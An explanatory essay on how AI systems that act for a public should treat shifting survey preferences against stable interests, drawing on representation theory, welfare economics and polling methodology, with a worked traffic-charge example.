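# How AI decision systems should weigh changing public preferences against stable interests

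## What people say they want and what serves them

An AI system that acts for a group of people works from some record of what they want, such as a monthly survey, letters to a ministry, a series of choices between two options or an interview transcript. People give different answers a week later, after a news story or when the question is reworded, while much of what makes their lives go well or badly changes slowly. The system's designers have to decide how closely it should follow the latest answers and what else it may follow instead. Political theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about a version of this choice faced by members of parliament.

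Tools that turn public input into policy advice are already in use. British officials sort free-text responses to government consultations with an AI tool called Consult. It processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, which informed the decision to abolish the regulator, Ofwat (Horton, *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, 2025). The government still limits access through a waiting list and plans a full rollout for 2027 (*Consult*, 2026). The transport department has a similar tool (Horton, *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, 2026). Taiwan gathered views on rules for Uber through Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements, and the United Nations uses a related service, Remesh, in peacebuilding (Revel and Pénigaud, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025). Agents that speak for one person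 are at an earlier stage. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform, open to the public, where AI agents deliberate for their users. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), the interviewer invited participants to let their agents trade spare solar power, but only inside a computer model. Agents that cast their owners' votes in real elections are still speculative, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) presents them that way. Computers help match real kidney donors with patients, but models trained on lay people's judgements about who should get a kidney are still research (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025; *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024).

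### The traffic-charge example

None of these cases is simple enough to think with, so an invented one will recur. A city has a traffic charge, and each month an AI system decides whether to keep the charge or suspend it. Its guide is a survey of 1,000 residents. Over eight months, support for the charge runs like this:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
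| Support (per cent) | 54 | 51 | 56 | 43 | 45 | 53 | 55 | 52 |

The fall in month 4 follows a widely reported accident. The accident may have taught residents something true about the charge, frightened them for a few weeks, or had nothing to do with the fall. It is impossible to tell which from the eight percentages alone, and the right decision in month 4 may depend on the answer.

### Preferences, interests and change

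A *stated preference* is what a person says they want in a survey, vote, comparison task or conversation. An *interest* is what actually makes the person's life or situation better. The two can differ, as when a resident with asthma opposes the charge because of its price but breathes more easily because of it. Whether the easier breathing outweighs the money, and who is entitled to judge, depends on which philosophical theory of interests one accepts. On most of these theories, a stated preference is at least evidence about an interest, and often good evidence, since residents know their own routes and budgets better than the city does.

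Interests are steadier than opinions, but they can change. A resident who takes a job across town gains an interest in cheap driving. If that resident then turns against the charge, the new answer reflects this change, and a system that kept to the old answer for the sake of stability would be acting on outdated interests.

*Volatility* is change in stated preferences over a short time, in one person or in a whole public. Individuals can change a lot while the public average stays the same. If 100 supporters of the charge turn against it in a month and 100 opponents start to support it, the city's average does not change, although 200 people have changed their minds. The average can also change when nobody has changed their mind, because different people answered. To see who changed, the city needs a *panel survey*, which asks the same people the same questions at several dates. An agent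 that acts for one resident has to get that resident's changes right, but the city's system acts on the total and can let opposite changes cancel out, unless there are so many that the answers begin to look like guesses.

A public's preference also depends on the rule used to count votes. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If only first choices count, *a* wins with four of the seven votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, *b* beats *a* by nine points to eight. A city that changed its counting rule between two surveys could therefore record a shift in opinion even though nobody had changed their mind. A yes-or-no question about a single charge avoids this problem, but a survey that offered three levels of charge would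 not.

Some apparent changes in public preferences come from how they are measured. *Measurement error* is the part of an answer caused by factors such as ambiguous wording, inattention or chance rather than by the person's view. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a choice is described or which aspect is stressed. For example, residents may respond differently to "a charge that pays for buses" and "a charge on driving to work", even though the charge is the same. Researchers who distrust quick answers sometimes look for a *considered opinion*, the view a person reports after receiving balanced information and discussing the issue.

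Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a public always has a true preference that a better instrument could reveal. A secret ballot shields voters from pressure, while an open one makes them answerable to their neighbours. The two can produce different results, and neither result is obviously the real will of the people. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that represent it, so the output of a tool like Polis should inform a decision but never bind one. The argument is persuasive about the collective will, but a resident who misread the question and ticked the wrong box has still made an error, whichever theory is right.

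People and programs also make mistakes when they interpret the answers. *Consult*, a record published by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) in May 2025, reports how an AI tool compared with human readers. Two policy advisers each sorted 200 responses to each of three consultation questions into themes, and a more senior adviser supplied the answers that counted as correct. The two advisers agreed with each other on themes only 62 per cent of the time. Each matched the senior adviser 70 to 73 per cent of the time, and the AI did so 62 per cent of the time, although this scoring gave no credit for getting some of a response's themes right. The AI did better at judging whether a response was for or against the proposal, matching the senior adviser about 85 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the people did. Misreadings at that rate do little harm to a total if they fall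 evenly on both sides, but can distort it considerably if they favour one side.

When an AI agent represents someone, it can be harder to tell whether that person's views have changed. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, writes a memory of the user's views and then joins deliberations on a schedule, usually while the user is away. It submits an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements competing to become the group's position. Users can edit everything, and any edit makes the platform recompute the group's result. But when a user rewrites an opinion, the platform can't tell whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. Low and colleagues propose asking the user. The two cases need different treatment because a misrepresentation was wrong from the start and may have distorted earlier deliberations too, while a change of mind doesn't make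 the earlier record inaccurate for the time it was made.

People's recorded opinions may stay the same only because nobody has looked at them. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but in one deliberation 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written unprompted began with the same phrase, so it seems unlikely that they faithfully represented 54 people.

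### Defer, smooth or discount

A system can respond to a changed preference in three ways. The first is to *defer*, which means acting on the latest stated preference. In month 4, the city's system would treat 43 per cent as the public's current view and act on it, whatever had caused the fall. Residents can easily check whether the system follows this rule, and its designers have little room to add their own opinions. But deferring turns every error and passing alarm into policy, and residents and delivery businesses would find it hard to plan around a charge that comes and goes by the month.

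To *smooth* is to act on an average of present and past stated preferences, or to wait until a change has lasted. Smoothing delays the system's response, so if the accident exposed a real danger, residents who saw it at once have to live with the old policy until the average shifts enough to change it.

To *discount* some stated preferences is to give them less weight because of how they arose or what they would lead to. If the city sets aside answers from residents who were shown a garbled question, it is still trying to find out what residents want. But if it gives frightened residents' answers less weight because it predicts that suspending the charge would be bad for them, it knows what they want and declines to do it. There may be good reasons for declining, but it becomes a problem when the city engages in *hidden paternalism*, which means overriding what people want for their supposed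 good while describing this as measurement or error correction.

### Delegates and trustees

Elected representatives faced this question long before AI systems existed. A representative can act as a *delegate*, who does what constituents say they want, or as a *trustee*, who follows their own judgement of what serves constituents. Edmund Burke gave the famous statement of the trustee's side on 3 November 1774, the day he was declared elected as one of Bristol's members of parliament. His fellow member had told the voters that their instructions ought to bind him, and Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*.

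Burke accepted that constituents' wishes should have "great weight" with a member of Parliament, who must always put their interest before his own. But he argued that the member also owes them his judgement, and that a member who gives it up to suit their opinion "betrays" them when he should be serving them. Burke said the voters' will ought to prevail if government were a matter of will. But he thought it was a matter of reason, so it made no sense for people who hadn't heard the arguments, and might be three hundred miles away, to fix the conclusion before the discussion. He also argued that Parliament serves one nation, so if Bristol formed a "hasty opinion" plainly opposed to the good of everybody else, its member should not support it.

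These grounds justify less than people sometimes claim. Voters' distance from the debate is a reason to inform them and ask again, though a weaker one now than in 1774. Harm to the rest of the country is a reason to refuse Bristol's voters even when they understand their own interest perfectly. Neither justifies overruling people purely for their own good, the case that should most worry the designer of an AI system. Burke's line about betrayal suggests that this can be justified too, but he offers little separate argument for it.

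The case for a trustee also depends on how good the trustee is. James Madison, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* places on the delegate's side, warned in the 1780s that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". A trustee with poor judgement does more damage than a delegate with no judgement, because the voters' preferences no longer restrain the trustee's decisions. The same worry applies in computing, where *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation with synthetic voters to test language models in both roles.

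Bristol's voters could remove Burke as their representative, but they could not keep him out of Parliament. According to an editor's introduction to the *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he went against their wishes on several issues, probably rightly in the editor's view, and had lost so much support by 1780 that he withdrew from the poll. He then took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and remained an MP until 1794. A city's AI system does not stand for election, so residents who dislike its judgement have to find an official who answers for it.

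When opinion is volatile, even a delegate's duty is unclear. In month 4, a delegate could follow either that month's 43 per cent or the majorities of the previous three months, and claim to be doing what residents say they want. Smoothing is therefore compatible with being a delegate. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes another approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as anticipatory representation, in which representatives aim at what voters will reward at the next election. A system that worked this way would spend month 4 forecasting what residents will think later, so it would be tracking a preference that nobody has yet stated.

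The trustee has the opposite difficulty, since interests can be so stable that they no longer depend on anyone's opinion. Pitkin (1967) finds this difficulty in Burke in *The Concept of Representation*, the standard modern study. Burke's interests are broad, few and largely economic, such as the mercantile and agricultural interests, and they exist objectively, apart from the individuals they affect. Birmingham elected no members to Parliament, but on Burke's theory it was still represented in a sense, because Bristol's members spoke for the trading interest, to which Birmingham also belonged. A change of opinion in Birmingham would not alter what its representation required. This approach is convenient for a designer but also dangerous, because a system built around a fixed "commuter interest" could operate without anyone ever consulting commuters.

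Pitkin's answer is to keep both demands. Representatives must be free to act on their understanding of people's interests, and people's preferences must count in judging how well the representatives have done. A representative who goes against those preferences must give reasons and should be judged on them. If the city's system kept the charge in month 4, "the fall may be an accident of sampling" and "suspending the charge would harm residents" would be separate reasons. Residents could object to each separately and ask which one had decided the matter. But the second kind of reason needs some account of what residents' interests are. Pitkin hints that people should have a say in defining their own interests, but never adequately explains how to identify them.

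## Deciding what counts as an interest

A designer who wants to weigh wishes against interests needs a way to tell what someone's interests are, a question Pitkin left open. Philosophers and economists have offered several answers. Most start from the person's own preferences and pick out the ones that matter, while others start from goods such as health that benefit people whether or not they ask for them. These answers give different results in ordinary cases, and each requires a system to measure something different.

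### Preferences that have lasted

Under the simplest proposal, a preference becomes an interest once a person has held it for long enough. A resident who has backed a traffic charge in every survey for two years would have an interest in keeping it, even if they opposed it for a month. The system needs a panel survey and a minimum duration. The proposal is attractive mainly because the system never has to judge anyone's reasons.

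But people can repeat an answer for years out of habit or because they have given up hope of anything else. Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, credits Jon Elster and Amartya Sen with an early form of this objection, which is that preferences are often *adaptive*: people adjust what they want to the circumstances they are used to. Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If a district lost its buses ten years ago and its residents have stopped wanting them, every survey will find the same lack of demand, and a system that equates lasting preferences with interests will treat buses as unimportant there. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes the same point about women who grew up with little schooling or legal protection and say they are content. In such cases the deprivation itself keeps the preference stable, so a longer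 record makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

Some adaptation is harmless. A resident who sold their car and came to enjoy walking has also adjusted to circumstances, and discounting their new preference would be insulting. To distinguish this resident from the one who gave up on buses, a system would need to know what options each had and, ideally, what each says after the city temporarily restores the missing option.

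Policies can also create the preferences that people later use to judge them, a problem that Hédoin takes from the economist Tyler Cowen. If residents dislike a proposed charge but come to like it after living with it, whether a survey shows support depends on when the city conducts it. Waiting for preferences to settle doesn't help, because they settle in favour of whatever the city did first.

### Preferences a better-informed person would have

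A more ambitious proposal is to consider what people would want if they were thinking well, rather than what they actually want. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Hédoin quotes, distinguished a person's explicit preferences from their "true" ones, which they would have after careful reflection and "in possession of all relevant information". Similarly, in *Nudge* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They want to prevent bad decisions that people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

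A system that used this definition would have to estimate a choice that nobody has ever made. This is occasionally easy. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different prices. If a household picks the more expensive tariff because the price lists are confusing, it seems safe to call the choice a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing.

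Other cases require a model of the mistakes. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about gambles with health, but some of the answers conflict. They first fit a model of how people actually choose, in which the patient gives some probabilities too much or too little weight and minds losses more than equal gains. They then remove both distortions, keep the patient's estimated valuation of each state of health, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average of those valuations). This is meant to be the treatment the patient would have chosen without the biases.

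### Whether there is anything to recover

Infante and colleagues call this kind of reconstruction *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it presupposes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They know of no psychological theory that supports such an agent. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, so economists cannot assume that removing psychological influences would leave consistent choices.

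In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the way the choice was presented is a poor reason to value the mug at more than twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so someone trying to correct errors in people's preferences can't tell from it which figure to change.

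The same difficulty arises with gambles. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many take the certain money in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second. Write *u* for the value of each prize and let nothing be worth zero. The first choice implies that 0.11 × *u*($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($2.5 million), and the second implies the reverse. If expected utility is the standard, one of the choices must change, but either change would restore consistency. The statistician Leonard Savage made both choices himself and, after reflection, changed the second. Infante and colleagues see no reason why somebody else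 shouldn't change the first. They also doubt that people who choose this way have misjudged the probabilities, since the experimenter has just stated them.

Their most general argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a copy of Joe, SuperReasoner, with perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which matters more, he makes no error by following his inclination to take the more prominent one, as Joe does. If a resident torn between cleaner air and a cheaper commute answers differently depending on a survey's wording, they may likewise have no settled preference between the two.

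### Replies to the objection

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. A woman might care about her health, know that sugar binges damage it, and regret each binge soon afterwards. One can say that she would stop if she were fully rational without supposing that a rational person is hiding inside her, because her concern, knowledge and regret are real and all support stopping. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

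Hausman's example suggests another definition, in which a person's interests are the preferences that fit best with the rest of what that person wants and believes. Instead of simulating an ideal thinker, the system looks for conflicts between a preference and the person's other attitudes, which requires more than a record of choices. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) argues in *What preferences for behavioral welfare economics?* that economists who want to separate the attitudes that matter for welfare from the rest need some notion of an error in deliberation, and that it isn't enough to treat preferences as dispositions defined by their role in behaviour. The city would therefore need to ask residents about their goals, beliefs and regrets as well as whether they support the charge. The definition's weakness is that several different sets of preferences can each be coherent. In the sugar example, only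 the binge conflicts with the person's other attitudes, but in the mug example, and for a resident who cares about both air and money, a system could resolve the conflict either way.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a dilemma about purified preferences. If they are supposed to exist already in people's heads, the claim is psychologically unrealistic. If they are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what those people want now. Someone who already knew everything would have no desire to read or learn, but that doesn't justify closing a library to people who still want to learn. Thoma proposes basing welfare on people's ends and treating their preferences between options as judgements about means, which can be wrong given those ends. Suppose a resident wants cleaner air above all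 and opposes the charge because they falsely believe it has no effect on traffic. Correcting that belief respects the resident's ends. Where someone's ends conflict and they have never decided between them, Thoma accepts that it may be indeterminate which option serves them better, and therefore defends a rule by the economists Bernheim and Rangel that leaves such cases undecided.

Le Grand (2018), in *Future Imperfect*, abandons reconstructed preferences and assumes that most people want as much wellbeing as possible over their whole lives. Jane, who is 18 and buys cigarettes, may know the risk of lung cancer but be unable to imagine having it at 65. A government that has observed many 65-year-olds with the disease can estimate what it would be like better than she can. Le Grand also offers a version that avoids this judgement about her lifetime wellbeing. It treats present Jane and future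 Jane as two parties to a contract, with the government negotiating for future Jane. Future Jane would have to offer something in return, such as a payment to present Jane for not smoking, which future Jane repays through tax. Neither version needs an inner agent. But the first replaces one difficulty with another, because the government has to compare Jane's pleasure at 18 with her suffering at 65, and she may not share the goal of maximising the total.

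Thoma's version seems the most useful to a designer, because it limits correction to cases where the person has stated a goal and is mistaken about how to reach it. For other cases, Infante and colleagues suggest a modest alternative called *regularisation*. An analyst may adjust inconsistent answers to fit a model, as long as nobody claims that the adjusted answers are what the person wanted all along. If the city's system needs a single number from a resident who gave two contradictory answers, it can produce one this way.

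### Objective goods

The designer could also start from a list of things that make lives go better, such as health, safety, income and education. The system would measure hospital admissions, air quality, accidents and household budgets, none of which change when someone rewrites the survey. A list also deals with adaptive preferences. In the district without buses, the system would find that residents can't reach a hospital, whatever they say about buses. Nussbaum's own answer to adaptation is a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that a society should secure for everyone.

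The main difficulty is deciding who writes the list of interests and who sets the weight of each item. Everyone agrees that both breathing and money are good for the resident with asthma. They disagree about how much money a given improvement in breathing is worth to that resident, which no air-quality sensor can measure. Residents differ about it too, often for good reasons, so a single set of weights will be wrong for many of them. Using the list to overrule someone also can't be justified as correcting a mistake. Infante and colleagues compare this to a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The child enjoys chocolate and isn't confused about anything, but the parent is applying a different standard.

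People who believe in objective goods need not impose them on others. Thoma points out that one can think people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them and still defer to them, out of respect for their autonomy or because outsiders usually know less about it than they do.

### Preferences that should not count

Some preferences raise a different problem because they are held with a clear head and aimed at somebody else. Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (1995, first published in 1986) starts with the objection that if only the amount of satisfaction matters, utilitarians can't distinguish a starving person's satisfaction at getting food from a sadist's satisfaction at hurting someone. The common remedy is to add rights that protect the victim. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too soon, and proposes to see first whether we can "launder" the dirty ones. Laundering filters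 preferences before they are added to the total, while rights block certain results whatever the total is.

Goodin argues that people hesitate to launder preferences because they think of a preference too narrowly, as nothing more than a ranking. Suppose two residents both rank keeping the charge above suspending it, one because they want fewer fumes outside a school and the other because they want poorer drivers out of the neighbourhood. Their rankings are identical, so a system has grounds for treating their answers differently only if it also records their reasons.

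Which preferences the filter should remove is controversial. Harsanyi would exclude those that come from "sadism, resentment, or malice", as well as those that rest on errors of fact or logic. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses a much wider range of candidates for removal: external preferences (roughly, preferences about what other people should have or do), political and moral preferences, altruistic and antisocial ones, and personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as disliking a bus because of who rides it. One reason to remove even kind preferences is to avoid double counting. If a grandmother supports the charge for the sake of a grandson with asthma, his health counts once in his own answer and again in hers. But a filter that wide would discard much of any survey about public policy, since such a survey is practically an invitation to say what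 one's city should be like.

In practice, people can also hide their motives. A resident who wants poorer drivers gone can write about fumes instead. Harsanyi's two exclusions have different justifications, which a designer should keep separate. Setting aside a factual error is meant to help the person who made it, while setting aside malice protects other people and may leave the malicious person worse off.

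### People whose values change

A person's values can change permanently without any error or malice, so a definition of interests based on preferences must specify which time's preferences count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes such cases. Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement that will send a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Blandine spent years preparing to become a musician, then suddenly lost the desire and now wants to study particle physics. In the same week, she receives a university place and an invitation to join a band.

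Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The person should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(*a*, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is how likely the present self thinks state *s* is, Uᵢ is how much self *i* values the outcome, and αᵢ is the weight that self *i* receives, which Pettigrew also lets vary with the state. The formula averages values across time but uses only the present self's beliefs. If residents learned a fact about the charge from the accident in month 4, a system that followed Pettigrew would use the new fact at once. It would average values only if the accident had changed what residents care about.

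The result can depend on how much weight past preferences get. Suppose Blandine's past selves rate music at 10 and physics at 2, while her present and future selves rate music at 3 and physics at 8. Physics wins by 8 to 3 if the past gets no weight, but music wins by 6.5 to 5 if the past gets half the weight. The result changes when the past gets about 38 per cent. This comparison assumes that a 10 from the younger Blandine means the same as a 10 from the older one, which is open to dispute.

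The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago, and would have given past wishes no weight. Derek Parfit had raised the question with his own youthful wish to be a poet, which did not depend on his still wanting it later. Pettigrew answers Brandt with a story about Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni can reasonably take that hope into account. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices, including the hours of study that won her the place in physics, so she can reasonably give their wishes some weight too. Pettigrew also argues that people who justly benefit from certain sacrifices are obliged to give weight to the wishes of those who made them. That is harder to accept, because Blandine changed her mind and Roshni's grandmother never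 did, and the comparison works only for someone who already sees Blandine as a series of separate selves.

For the general case, Pettigrew adopts Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected, for instance by shared memories, beliefs and values. He finds that rationality rules out hardly any of the weights we could give those selves. So a system can't learn how much Fernando's retired self should count from data about him, however much it has. Someone has to decide, and Fernando has a better claim to do so than the designer.

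Before averaging values, a system has to work out whether they have changed. Pettigrew contrasts two lifelong atheists who ask for a priest as they are dying. Bill is terrified, and Pettigrew thinks he still holds his old values but fear has stopped him from acting on them. Brenda was converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* while she was healthy, shortly before a car accident, and her request expresses what she now believes. A log of their answers would contain the same late reversal for both. Some of the residents who turned against the charge in month 4 may be like Bill and others like Brenda.

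Sometimes a choice determines which values a person will have. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will wish to be single if they marry and wish to be married if they stay single. Under a rule of following later preferences, both options would be wrong. Bykvist argues that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to what you should do. On this view, the wish to be married that this person would have if single is no reason to marry, and the same applies to the wish to be single that they would have if married.

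### From one person to a public

Combining the interests of one person's different selves is a smaller version of the problem a city faces with its residents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers the general problem of turning individual votes, preferences or levels of welfare into a collective result. Residents' interests would still conflict even if they never changed and the city knew them perfectly.

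Suppose the charge raises the wellbeing of 550 residents by 2 points each and of 50 residents with severe asthma by 8 points each, but lowers the wellbeing of 400 drivers by 4 points each. Judged by majority, the public has an interest in keeping the charge, since 600 people gain and 400 lose. Judged by total wellbeing, the public has an interest in suspending the charge, since the gains add up to 1,500 points and the losses to 1,600. Giving priority to the people in the worst health favors keeping the charge, but giving priority to the poorest favors suspending it if they are mostly drivers.

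No technical result removes the need to choose. Adler explains that social choice theory identifies which conditions on a collective ranking can hold together. Its most famous result, Arrow's theorem, is that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can always give a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving no one person the power to dictate the outcome. The public is also unlikely to agree on a rule unprompted. Elster (1986) sees no reason to expect people to converge on what a just redistribution would be, even setting aside that most of them want it to favour themselves.

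A designer who weighs the 43 per cent support in month 4 against "the public's stable interest" in the charge has therefore already chosen a rule for combining individual interests. Drivers who lose under that rule can object to it even if they accept every measurement behind it, but only if the city has told them which rule it uses.

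## Checking whether public opinion has moved

Before weighing the 43 per cent in month 4 against anything else, the city should check that opinion about the charge has changed. The percentage could have fallen by chance. It could also have fallen because different people answered, the question changed, or the policy itself changed. In each case, every resident could hold the same view as before.

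### Sampling error

The city surveys only 1,000 residents, so its figure will usually differ slightly from the true one. If it picks residents at random, the typical size of this error, called the *standard error*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who support the charge and *n* is the number of respondents. With *p* near one half and *n* = 1,000, that is about 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of such surveys will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, which gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points.

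The margin of error for a change between two surveys is wider than for a single survey, because both surveys have sampling error. Pollsters rarely report it, as Franklin (2002) points out in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*. The two standard errors combine to √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points, so the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 4.4 points. The move from 54 to 51 per cent is therefore no evidence of change, although it doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same. The fall from 56 to 43 is about three times the margin. Measuring from month 3, the highest reading so far, makes the fall look larger, but month 4 is also nearly 11 points below the average of the first three months.

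A system that runs this test every month will raise some false alarms. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* (2016) gives the example of the 590 national polls on the 2012 US presidential election, about 30 of which should have fallen outside their own margins by chance alone. Pew advises waiting to see whether a surprising result turns up again. Several small moves in the same direction can also be good evidence of a trend, even if no two consecutive surveys differ by more than the margin.

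In a small group, support has to change much more before the city can rule out chance. If 160 of the 1,000 respondents are drivers from one district, support among them would have to move by about 11 points. Real surveys also have errors that the formula leaves out, such as missing people without a phone. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, in which the real margin was 6 to 7 points rather than the usual 3. Some of those errors would affect every monthly survey in the same way and so cancel out when the city compares months, but only if the same kinds of people keep answering.

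### Who answered

Polls showed Barack Obama losing his lead after a poor first debate against Mitt Romney on 3 October 2012, and most commentators concluded that voters had switched. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of them had not. In Pew's surveys, Obama led by 51 to 42 per cent in mid-September and was level with Romney just after the debate. But the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47 to 42 per cent. Since nobody's 2008 vote could have changed, either people's memories had shifted or fewer Democrats were answering.

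Separate samples could not show whether voters had changed their minds or different people had answered, so the researchers used a panel survey of people on the Xbox gaming platform. They analysed 83,283 users who had answered at least once before the debate. When they weighted the answers to match the electorate's age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support dropped much as it had in other polls. When they also matched party, ideology and 2008 vote, which users had reported on joining, most of the drop disappeared. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats had been less likely to take the survey. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), fewer than 2 per cent of respondents changed their vote preference in the final month of the campaign. The panel was 93 per cent male, so the result depends heavily on the weighting, though the panel included more than 5,000 women.

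An accident in the news could also change who answers a survey about traffic. Suppose 30 per cent of drivers and 80 per cent of other residents support the charge, and nobody changes their mind. Support in the survey would still fall from 56 to 43 per cent if the share of drivers among respondents rose from 48 to 74 per cent. The city would easily notice a change that large if it had asked respondents whether they drive. A smaller change could still account for part of the fall.

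### Whether the questions are comparable

A system that collects results from several pollsters, or from the news, may end up comparing answers to different questions. PRRI's *Tracking Shifts in Support for Trump's Detention and Deportation Policies* reports that in 2024, 47 per cent of Americans agreed with deporting immigrants who were in the country illegally, even if that took encampments guarded by the military. In September 2025, 37 per cent agreed with holding them in "internment camps" until deportation. PRRI acknowledges that the new wording may explain some of the drop. Wording can have a very large effect. iMediaEthics' *What Pew's Defense of Polling Accuracy Tells Us* reports that Pew found a 15-point margin in favour of a government surveillance programme, while Gallup found a 16-point margin against it.

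Guenther (2026), in *Excess Media Volatility*, measured how unstable opinion looks to someone who ignores such differences. The study concerns American views on immigration, which politicians sometimes call too volatile to guide policy. An AI coding tool collected 704 articles published by 31 news outlets between 2000 and 2025, and extracted the polls they cited. In 214 of the articles, the polls were detailed enough to calculate the share of people opposed to immigration among those who took a side. This share crossed the 50 per cent line 45 per cent of the time from one article to the next. By comparison, it crossed the line only 8 per cent of the time in responses to a question Gallup has asked since 1965, on whether immigration should be increased, decreased or kept at its present level.

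The articles cited questions about walls, deportation, refugees and many other topics, and a person can consistently want both tighter borders and protection for refugees. Only about a tenth of the cited polls used a neutral question that pollsters repeat word for word, and the results of those polls varied only slightly more than Gallup's. Another 86 per cent of the cited polls offered no middle option, although 35 to 40 per cent of Americans choose "present level" when Gallup offers it.

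Guenther calls the study a proof of concept. The AI tool made some critical mistakes, such as leaving out obvious filters, and Guenther checked a sample of its work rather than coding all 704 articles by hand. The articles also came from targeted searches, which may favour ones that feature polls prominently.

The crossing rates also exaggerate the contrast. The media-cited polls average 51 per cent against immigration, so small differences between them will often cross the line, while Gallup's average of 66 per cent leaves much more room. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average, is a fairer comparison. It was 1.5 times as large for the articles as for Gallup, which is still a real difference but a much smaller one than the crossing rates of 45 and 8 suggest.

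Gallup's own series has also been less steady than Guenther suggests. In Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026), the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28 per cent in 2020 to 55 per cent in 2024, then fell to 30 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in 2026. On Guenther's measure, the anti-immigration share rose from 45 to 77 per cent in four years. The question's wording was the same throughout, and the changes are much too large to be sampling error.

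Studies that follow the same people over time find less change. *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes* (Kustov, Laaker and Reller, 2020) uses nine panel surveys from the United States and western Europe, some of which covered the 2008 financial crisis, Europe's refugee crisis or the Brexit referendum. In the Dutch panel, 58 per cent of people gave the same answer in 2009 as in 2008, and 50 per cent gave their 2008 answer in 2017. If 42 per cent had really changed their minds each year and never changed back, almost nobody would have given their 2008 answer in 2017.

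Much of the variation therefore looks like measurement error around a steady view. To reduce that error, Kustov and colleagues averaged each person's answers to several questions. The correlation between Dutch respondents' first and last answers, which would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else, was 0.51 for single questions and 0.72 for the average of six. The researchers also fitted a model that separates the error from the underlying attitude:

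*x*ₜ = α*Y*ₜ + *e*ₜ  and  *Y*ₜ = β*Y*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is a person's answer at time *t*, *Y*ₜ is their underlying attitude, α links the attitude to the answer, *e*ₜ is measurement error and *d*ₜ is real change. A β near 1 means the attitude carries over almost entirely from one survey to the next. When they fitted the model to three of the panels, the lowest β was 0.93.

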